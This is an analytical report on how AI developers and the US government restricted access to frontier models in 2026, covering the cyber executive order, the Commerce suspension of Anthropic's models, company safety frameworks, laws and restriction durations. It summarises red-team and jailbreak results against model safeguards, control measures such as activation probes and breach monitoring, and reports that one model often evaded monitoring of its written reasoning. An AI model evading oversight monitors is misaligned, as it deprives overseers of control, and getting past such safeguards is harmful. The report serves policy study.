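President Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. He had rejected a draft on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The signed version set the limit at 30 days.

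*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps.

1. Officials build a classified test of cyber ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still developing meets that threshold.
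3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get early access to strengthen critical infrastructure.

News reports, including the Associated Press story in ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), described the 30 days as coming before public release. The order puts them before release to "other trusted partners" and does not limit how long the partners' phase lasts. The public could therefore wait much longer than 30 days without anyone violating the order.

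Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to create a licensing requirement. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) nevertheless describes the system as "voluntary in form" with significant machinery behind it. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that the industry still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory. The order also creates no right enforceable in court. This wording is standard, but it means that a developer that disputes the NSA's decision cannot appeal under the order itself.

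### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's public release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it could ensure compliance only by disabling both models for everyone. Andrew Reddie, a researcher at Berkeley, said in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that shutting the models down completely may also have served a political purpose. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known use of US export controls against a specific advanced AI model.

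The government's letter gave no details of its concern. The trigger was a report from an Amazon researcher, which the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed to officials. It described a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that officials also worried about Chinese access to Mythos.

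Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws, which the company said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases, since no developer can prevent narrow jailbreaks.

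Security experts mostly agreed. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organized an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by June 16. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter described Mythos-class models as good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and said that Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and Moonshot's Kimi 2.7 could review code in a similar way. After reading an analysis of Amazon's research, Stamos told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action.

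The signatories had an interest in the outcome, since many use these models at work and Stamos is an executive at an AI security company. Their argument also covers only what Amazon's researcher demonstrated. A technique that exposes minor flaws might expose serious ones with more effort, and AISI had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 before its release. But the government had that information before the launch, because its own testers and AISI had taken part in the red-teaming. It did not publish any evidence stronger than the Amazon report.

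The remedy also fitted the stated problem badly. Someone who can get around Fable 5's safeguards is dangerous regardless of nationality, but the directive as written shut out British hospital staff and left the model open to American criminals. A nationality rule made more sense if officials mainly feared Chinese access, though it would not stop anyone who used stolen API keys.

### Whether using a model is an export

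The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department relied on two provisions. One is a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including Russia and China, although the letter covered all foreign nationals and mentioned no such use. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

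The department then had to show that letting someone use the model counts as an export. Export rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Anthropic's users receive the model's answers, but not its weights or code. The department has said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

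Its likely reply is that distillation makes access nearly as good as a copy. The essay responds that people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, and the deemed-export rule still excludes that version.

Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available. On June 18, a bipartisan group of House members asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the directive's legal justification, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls* (2026). On June 23, the company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court, partly on the ground that the models' outputs are protected informational material. Commerce lifted the controls about a week later, so it remains unsettled whether it could legally impose similar controls on the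 next model.

### Approved customers in late June

Two decisions on June 26 gave the government control over a customer list. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. His letter removed the licence requirement for organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Reddie describes the listed organizations as major American firms and government agencies.

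The version with fewer safeguards returned while Fable 5, which had more, stayed offline. That is consistent with the logic of restricted access, but organizations too small to be on the approved list lost access even to Fable 5.

On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and offered it to about 20 customers approved by the administration, whom it did not name. The company said that Sol did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold but acknowledged that there could be unforeseen risks, especially if people combined the model with other tools. It had agreed to the arrangement after negotiations that included a call between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Lutnick. The framework the executive order called for did not yet exist, so officials were approving customers without written rules.

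By July 1, Commerce had lifted its controls and Anthropic was restoring both models after an interruption of nearly three weeks. According to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026), the company still did not know why Commerce had imposed them. OpenAI released Sol to the public later that month, after further testing by CAISI.

Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. The June episode met none of those conditions. It showed that a government can restrict a hosted model within hours, even where its legal power to do so is doubtful.

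### A framework that only participants can read

The administration finished its framework by the start of August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials had begun going through the details with industry on August 4, and that only participating companies would see them. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those companies. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

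A coalition from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. Large developers can plan their release dates around rules that small developers have not read and cannot prepare for.

Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train a model to do badly on them and foreign rivals could learn what American agencies worry about. But they could keep the tests secret and still disclose how many customers they had approved, what criteria they used, how long reviews took and how a rejected company can appeal.

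Later arrangements did not settle those matters. On September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. Its four layers of controls cover how companies monitor their models, not who may use them. In October the president created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report due in 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due in early February 2027.

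At a meeting on December 3, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The government's role in choosing users continues most clearly in Anthropic's top cyber tier, Specialized Access, where the government and the company have reviewed applications together since October.

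### Whether government-only use is safer

If a dangerous model is restricted to government agencies, few novices or criminal groups can get access to it. Agencies can run it on isolated networks, their staff hold security clearances, and an employee who leaks it can go to prison. Agencies can also run tests that need classified knowledge, such as how nuclear weapons work, which a private company shouldn't have.

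Tools held by governments have leaked before. The NSA developed EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Two months later, Russian military hackers targeted Ukraine with NotPetya, malware that used EternalBlue to spread around the world. American officials estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

NotPetya also began with a government using a cyber weapon as it intended, but the weapon spread beyond its target. The earlier calculation of expected harm left out this kind of user. In its first invented example, restricting a model to approved customers still left $22.3 million of harm a year. If closing the program to everyone outside government removed all of that harm, a yearly chance of about one in 450 of an accident on NotPetya's scale would cancel the saving ($22.3 million ÷ $10 billion ≈ 0.22%). The example's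 inputs are invented, so the exact figure matters little, but a tier that prevents many small crimes can still be more dangerous than a broader one if its members run offensive operations.

Much of the benefit would also disappear. Mozilla could repair Firefox quickly because it had access to the model itself, and most important software belongs to companies or volunteers. A government agency that found flaws in that software might not report them. The US government uses a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for its own operations. The NSA reportedly used the flaw behind EternalBlue for more than five years before Microsoft learned of it.

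Oversight is weaker too. Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor how commercial customers use their hosted models, but a developer will usually see little or nothing of what happens on a classified network, and journalists and courts see even less. *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* warns about governments using harmful capabilities that companies build or test. Training a model to refuse less also weakens its internal limits on its own mistakes. AISI's incident in July showed that expert staff don't remove that risk.

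Government-only access therefore looks safer for short tests by specialists, such as those at AISI and CAISI, who have no operational use for the results. It is much harder to support the claim that it is safer for routine military or intelligence use, because the evidence is secret and the rules on use are looser. A developer could ask these users for what it asks of a security firm, including a named purpose, a log that someone outside the unit checks and a right to withdraw access. The Pentagon's response to Anthropic's two refusals suggests that the right to withdraw access would be hard to get.

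Allied governments had little say in these decisions. The European Commission confirmed on June 1 that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The directive came eleven days later and made no exception for allies. As written, it also barred the foreign staff of AISI, which had just helped test Fable 5's safeguards. In August, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

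An allied country gains from the patches that American partners produce, but it can't use the model on its own tax system or power grid. It also has to plan for losing access overnight. It could instead pay for a model of its own or download one such as China's Kimi K3, which American officials can't switch off.

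## What company safety frameworks and laws say about restricted release

American officials had no written rules for choosing the OpenAI customers they approved in June 2026. Most large developers do publish rules for their own releases, called frontier safety frameworks, which tie dangerous capability levels to required protections. The European Union, California and New York have also passed laws on the most powerful models. These frameworks and laws are fairly detailed about the checks that come before a release but vague about when a restriction should end.

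### Restricted access as a safeguard at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. In each area a model can reach a "High" or a "Critical" level. OpenAI designed the framework to address harms that amount to the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

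OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it gives outsiders a model rated High in cybersecurity or biology, regardless of how many customers the model will have. It can rely on three kinds of claims about malicious users.

| Claim | Examples of measures | Examples of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness: users cannot get the dangerous help | Training the model to refuse, removing dangerous knowledge | Red-teaming, jailbreak bounties |
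| Usage monitoring: OpenAI catches misuse before the harm grows too large | Automated detection, human review, bans | Detection accuracy, time taken to fix a known jailbreak |
| Trust-based access: the people admitted will not misuse the model | Identity checks, special usage policies, rate limits, gradual widening | Widening access while watching for abuse |

One sufficiently strong claim is enough for each plausible route to severe harm. OpenAI could therefore, in principle, offer a model that refuses no cyber requests if it had good reason to trust every user. Its Cyber models come close to this, although OpenAI also monitors their users.

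Trust-based access has the weakest test of the three. OpenAI lists gradually widening access both as a safeguard and as the way to check that the safeguard works. As in any restricted phase, that check provides little information about attackers kept out by vetting. The claim about trust-based access also covers only malicious users. If a model might cause harm by itself, OpenAI needs separate evidence, for example that the model follows instructions or that monitors would stop it.

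The April 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the misuse safeguards "fine directions" but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The objection still holds, because OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk without giving a number or a required amount of testing. Clymer and colleagues, by contrast, propose that developers set a risk threshold in advance.

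OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can act without the group's participation. A board committee oversees these decisions and the board can reverse them, but nobody outside the company has to approve them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

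OpenAI must reassess a model when a significant change in how it is deployed means the earlier safety reports no longer apply. Its examples are releasing the weights, letting customers train the model further and adding major features. Opening a restricted model to the public should count too if the earlier report relied on trusting the users. OpenAI sets no specific condition or deadline for ending a restriction.

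OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI could therefore widen access without learning anything new about its own model's safety.

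### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists access control among the main types of protection for advanced models. Companies differ in how they use access control.

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company give trusted users a version of a model with reduced safeguards if it showed that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. As written, this is stricter than OpenAI's rule because Anthropic had to compare the restricted version with the standard one.

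The best-known restriction of 2026 was Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that this decision did not stem from the policy's requirements. Because the restriction was voluntary, Anthropic could end it without meeting any condition in the policy.

Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since February 24, 2026, dropped Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. It now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

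Anthropic's argument is stronger when competitors are close, as OpenAI was within weeks of the Mythos announcement. But Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and a promise that depends on that judgement is hard for outsiders to enforce. Without the pledge, limiting access matters more, because a developer that keeps building needs a way to handle models it can't show are safe for everyone. Six weeks after the change, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.

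Anthropic can still choose to pause. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article relaying TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels". If a model reaches one, an internal governance body must approve a safety case. In the February 2025 version, this review came before general availability, which seems to have left room for a limited release without it. The September update described the reviews as coming before external launches and extended them to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The safety case may take account of who the users are.

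Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, contains the clearest rule. If Meta rates a model's risk as "high", it does not release the model and limits access to a core research team until protections reduce the risk to "moderate". If it rates the risk as "critical", it stops development. Meta itself decides when the risk has fallen enough to end the restriction. The rule has no intermediate stage for release to vetted outside partners, although most of the restricted releases of 2026 are of that kind.

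| Framework | Does limited access count as a safeguard? | Level that triggers the rules | What the developer must show before wider release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes, as trust-based access | High | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | Chief executive or delegate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Yes, if other controls give equivalent assurance | Models that need ASL-3 protections | Safeguards robust to persistent misuse | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
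| Google DeepMind, 2025 | It can form part of a safety case | A critical capability level | An adequate safety case | Internal governance body |
| Meta, 2025 | Limited access is the required response | High | Risk reduced to moderate | Senior leadership |

### Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best test of these rules so far, because Astra was the first model the company placed at its highest level, Critical. OpenAI's rules require it to "halt further development" of a model rated Critical in cybersecurity until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

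| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What its framework provides |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Said it could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet new controls | Extra safeguards during development for a model that has reached Critical or is forecast to |
| August 18 | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run | A halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
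| August 28 | Restarted the large run under new requirements | The same |
| September 1 | Confirmed Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release | Review by the advisory group, then a decision by the chief executive or delegate |
| September 3 | Began releasing Astra, with advanced cyber functions held back | Sufficient safeguards before deployment |
| November 5 | Opened GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers | A review of every frontier model before external release |

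OpenAI says the two-week pause was mainly a response to the Hugging Face breach. Work on Astra continued in part after August 7. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that some Astra training and tests met the new requirements, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused.

Under the new controls, detectors inspected the model's internal activity at each step and passed suspicious cases to stronger automated investigators. If the system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerted staff at once, and they were expected to stop the activity unless they established within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it covered.

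On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on August 7. In other cases it had treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. On a looser reading, the halt applied only until OpenAI had specified suitable controls, and work that already met them could continue. The looser reading fits the wording better, but it lets OpenAI both set the standard and decide when it has met it.

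OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18 it promised to develop the framework further, but it still cited the April 2025 version when it confirmed the level two weeks later. The appendices to that version describe security controls and example safeguards for High only. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer version, so outsiders can't compare Astra's protections with a Critical standard in the framework.

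OpenAI also restricted Astra internally at first, before letting staff use it more widely as a coding agent, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It used the experience to design its monitoring of outside customers. On September 9, OpenAI added a caution that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. This limits how much anyone can infer from a short internal trial.

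For the public release, OpenAI relied mostly on robustness and monitoring, since anyone could try to get past the safeguards. It restricted only Astra's advanced cyber functions. At launch, the public version allowed defensive tasks such as secure code review but blocked exploit writing, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

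OpenAI planned to extend the advanced functions from its first testers to Daybreak Blue, but it did not name a test that the testers' use had to pass. Meanwhile, Astra's uses grew, and by September 29 OpenAI had added an appendix to the system card on "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. A major new feature can require a new assessment under the framework, and the appendix suggests OpenAI recognized this.

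OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers out of concern that it could make cyberattacks much worse in the wrong hands (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Unlike at the launch of GPT-5.6 Cyber, OpenAI published a system card with the launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*. OpenAI planned to open the model to all approved Daybreak Red customers "over the coming weeks" (UA.News, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*), but the plan did not include a safety condition for ending the restriction.

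### Whether a few partners count as a release

Laws on advanced AI could have exempted small releases, but the EU and California definitions contain no minimum number of customers.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer's duties begin when it places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. Supply counts if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it is free. Giving a restricted model to one European bank would therefore probably trigger the same duties as selling it to everyone. For the most powerful models, these duties include testing the model, reducing systemic risks, securing it and reporting serious incidents. Research and testing before a model reaches the market are generally exempt. A developer could probably delay the EU duties by admitting only American partners at first, but supplying the model to European customers later would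 trigger them.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its examples of safety measures include filters, training a model to refuse some requests, and staged access. To stage access, a developer can limit API use to vetted users, widen access gradually based on monitoring after release, or hold back the weights at first. If the systemic risk is unacceptable, signatories must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

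The code names monitoring as the evidence for wider access but doesn't specify how much monitoring a developer needs or what it must show. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but still has to meet the Act's duties.

California's SB 53 has a similarly broad definition of deployment: making a model available to a third party for use, copying, modification or combination with other software. The law excludes access given primarily for developing or evaluating the model. Giving AISI access for safety tests would therefore not count as deployment, but giving a Glasswing partner access to repair its own software probably would.

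It is unclear how this applies to testers who also do useful work with the model. A company that gives a model to 50 security firms might call this an evaluation, while the firms use the model to serve their clients. The test is the primary purpose, so the company's label should not settle the question. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, with no lighter requirement for a release to a few customers. An unlocked version might need its own report if its extra training counts as a substantial modification.

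New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped that ban when they brought the act closer to California's law. A release to a few commercial partners will probably count as deployment in New York too.

None of the three laws sets a condition for ending a restriction. SB 53 instead requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, so the framework's content matters.

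OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 28, is the document the company designated under SB 53. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. These thresholds are far lower than those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, so more kinds of harm count. But its highest cyber tier, which matches the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of Critical, doesn't require OpenAI to halt development. OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable. If California enforces only the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the *Preparedness Framework*'s promise to halt may remain voluntary.

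OpenAI says it adapts its protections to how it releases a model, and records why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. Opening a restricted model to the public would be an obvious condition to list. OpenAI does not promise to publish the list or to treat any particular number of new customers as a trigger. For models covered by the EU rules, it will update its safety report if further training materially changes a model's abilities or if new uses materially increase the risk. Otherwise, it decides every six months whether an update is needed, and may skip one if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

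In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed common industry standards that would require companies to prove they had adequate safeguards before a model passed each agreed capability limit. For the first limit, they want the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the model. According to InfoCom, the proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play. The standards would clarify what evidence a more capable model needs, but a developer would still need a separate rule for deciding when to let more people use it.

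## How long restrictions last and what commercial pressure does to them

Neither the companies' frameworks nor the laws set a condition for ending a restriction, so developers decide case by case, while rivals release models and customers ask for access. The next table lists the best-known cases in which a developer kept a whole model from the public. For models that are still closed, the length is counted up to December 1, 2026.

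| Model | Restriction began | Opened to the public | Length | What the developer cited on opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest size | February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months | No strong evidence of misuse |
| GPT-3 interface | June 2020 | November 2021 | 17 months | Progress on safeguards |
| DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | September 2022 | Under 6 months | Safety systems improved by real use |
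| Voicebox | June 2023 | **Never** | 41 months so far | |
| Sora | February 2024 | December 2024 | 10 months | Launched with limits on uploads of real people |
| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | **Never** | 29 months so far | |
| Mythos Preview, followed by Fable 5 | April 7, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 63 days | New safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | 13 days | Government agreement after more testing |
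| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | **Never** | 2 months so far | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026 | October 13, 2026 | 13 days | Stronger protections against misuse |

Seven of the ten phases have ended, and those seven lasted a little over six months on average. That average is too low because it leaves out the three models that are still closed, and longer phases are more likely to be unfinished. Including the time those three have been closed so far raises the average to almost 12 months, which is a minimum because their phases have not ended.

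The Kaplan–Meier method, which statisticians use when some cases are unfinished, gives the estimated share of models still closed as time passes. Two of the ten models opened after 13 days, leaving 80% closed. One of the remaining eight opened after 63 days, leaving 70%. GPT-6.1 Astra then drops out of the count because its status after two months is not yet known. One of the other six opened after six months, leaving 58%, and one of the remaining five after nine months, leaving 47%. The median restricted phase therefore lasts nine months, compared with six months if only finished phases are counted.

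Ten well-known cases are not a fair sample, and they omit models that developers never announced. But the four completed phases that started before 2026 lasted 10.5 months on average, compared with one month for the three that started in 2026. Part of this gap exists because the 2026 phases had less time to run. A phase that began in April 2026 could not have lasted 17 months by December. Still, three of the four whole models restricted in 2026 opened within 63 days, and none of the earlier ones opened that fast.

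Developers now split their models into a guarded version for the public and an unlocked version with restricted access. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, but it did release Fable 5, a guarded successor of similar strength. The public restriction ended after 63 days (apart from the government-ordered suspension later in June), while the restriction on the unlocked version continued. Google did the same with Argon.

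| Unlocked version | Who can use it | Restricted since | Length by December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's voice cloning | Eligible customers | March 2024 | At least 31 months |
| Anthropic's Mythos models | Vetted organizations | April 2026 | Almost 8 months |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | Daybreak Red customers | August 2026 | Over 3 months |
| Argon without cyber guardrails | Fairwind partners | September 2026 | 2 months |
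| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | November 2026 | Under 1 month |

As far as is publicly known, none of these five has opened to everyone, so their average length can't be calculated yet. Counting both kinds of restriction together would make the result depend on which half of a split model someone recorded. Argon's restriction, for example, lasted 13 days if one half is recorded and is still in place if the other is.

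Developers widen access to unlocked versions within their approved groups. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to all of Daybreak Red on the same day it launched GPT-6 Cyber for a few customers. The older model's abilities had not changed, but the stronger model made it less sensitive by comparison.

### From missing safeguards to Fable 5 in a week

On June 2, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop" the safeguards needed for general release. On June 9 it released Fable 5. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the company said it had been improving the safeguards for months and that they were "now robust enough for a general release".

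Few of Anthropic's own rules restricted the new model's release. In February it had dropped its pledge to pause development, and it placed the model in the lower of two cyber risk tiers in its compliance framework. In the system card, Anthropic describes the extra safeguards as voluntary.

The safeguards first screen all traffic with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained to recognize harmful cyber requests, and the two together decide whether to block it. To test the safeguards, Anthropic gave attackers tasks such as writing ransomware or exploiting a flaw. It chose tasks that its older Opus models could usually complete, so that failures would be due to the safeguards and not the model's lack of skill.

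| Test | What the attackers faced | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on single tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 |
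| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | About five days on each of two methods | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, another testing company | The classifiers, on one ransomware task | About 20 hours | No success |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step attacks |

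The most-quoted result, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, comes from people attacking Opus 4.8, and Anthropic acknowledges that its probes are not identical to those on Fable 5. The bounty's only direct evidence on Fable 5 is 2,000 submissions. If those testers worked at the same pace as the public ones, they spent about 20 hours, and by the rule of three, no jailbreaks in 20 hours is compatible with a rate of one every seven hours. Participants also could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might.

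The automated attacker's 5% success rate is better evidence because the attacker could rewind. That rate is a clear improvement on Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

AISI's findings are the least favorable to Anthropic. Its testers got answers to single offensive questions within hours. About two days later, they sometimes got the model to take several steps of an attack, though they could not reliably complete a long one. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". AISI's progress came close to that limit, and AISI was still testing changes that might have completed its attack when Anthropic released the model.

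The statements of June 2 and June 9 may be consistent. On June 2 Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. The safeguards it released a week later were stronger than before but imprecise. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate work would go to the weaker model. Anthropic may have met the requirement for strength early by temporarily giving up precision.

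That explains what changed in the product, but it doesn't show that new evidence arrived that week. The public bounty had received its 100,000 attempts by June 5, so testing was well under way when Anthropic wrote that the safeguards did not exist. The system card doesn't give dates for the automated tests. An outsider can see that Anthropic had real evidence by June 9, but can't tell whether the evidence or the launch date came first.

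### Two weeks with Gemini 4 Argon

Google gave more notice of its plan. On September 30, it said it would gather feedback from early testers while improving its guardrails, then open Argon "as soon as possible", according to *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* (The Indian Express). It had not given a date, according to *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026). Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release.

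On October 13, Google opened the model to paying developers and businesses, and to subscribers to its AI Pro and AI Ultra plans. Kavukcuoglu announced it as "now available for everyone", although Digital Trends pointed out that free users still had no access.

Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon: protezioni contro usi illeciti del modello*, an Italian article, reported that Google had improved its protections at the same time. It described three layers of defense against jailbreaks: one analyzes the request and the conversation, another looks inside the model for harmful requests that appear harmless, and the third monitors the model's reasoning and can stop a conversation that turns dangerous. In Google's tests, Argon followed instructions hidden in a web page, code or an email only 0.7% of the time. Google had also trained it to stay within system boundaries and stop to ask for human confirmation.

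Much of this was already in place on September 30. Kanchwala's article, published the next day, lists internal and external red-teaming, resistance to hidden instructions, and monitoring of the model's internal activity, reasoning and actions. Google may have strengthened each of these safeguards during the two weeks, but neither account identifies one that changed because of testers' feedback.

Google also published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on October 13, introduced Google's approach to safety and security. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the model card and safety report in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards* (2026). He reported that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached several of its capability thresholds, and that the red-team results "satisfied required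 launch thresholds". He often could not tell what the scores in the safety report meant. He also noted that Argon could often get past monitoring of its written reasoning, though doing so made it somewhat worse at hard tasks. That weakens one of the safeguards Google relied on, although a model that has to hide its reasoning may be less useful for a complicated attack.

A 13-day restricted phase does not prove that Google rushed. GPT-5.6 Sol's restricted phase also lasted 13 days and also ran alongside government testing. The government's process allows up to 30 days, so the length of a phase may depend on how quickly officials finish as well as on the developer.

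### What developers gain by opening

Google released Argon after a bad year for its AI business. It had not released a flagship model since November 2025, and had cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro, which its chief executive had promised for June. Demis Hassabis had stepped aside as head of Google DeepMind and several leaders of the Gemini project had left, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. Kanchwala reported that the delay and the departures worried investors. Each additional week of restricted access would have lengthened the gap between Google's flagship releases.

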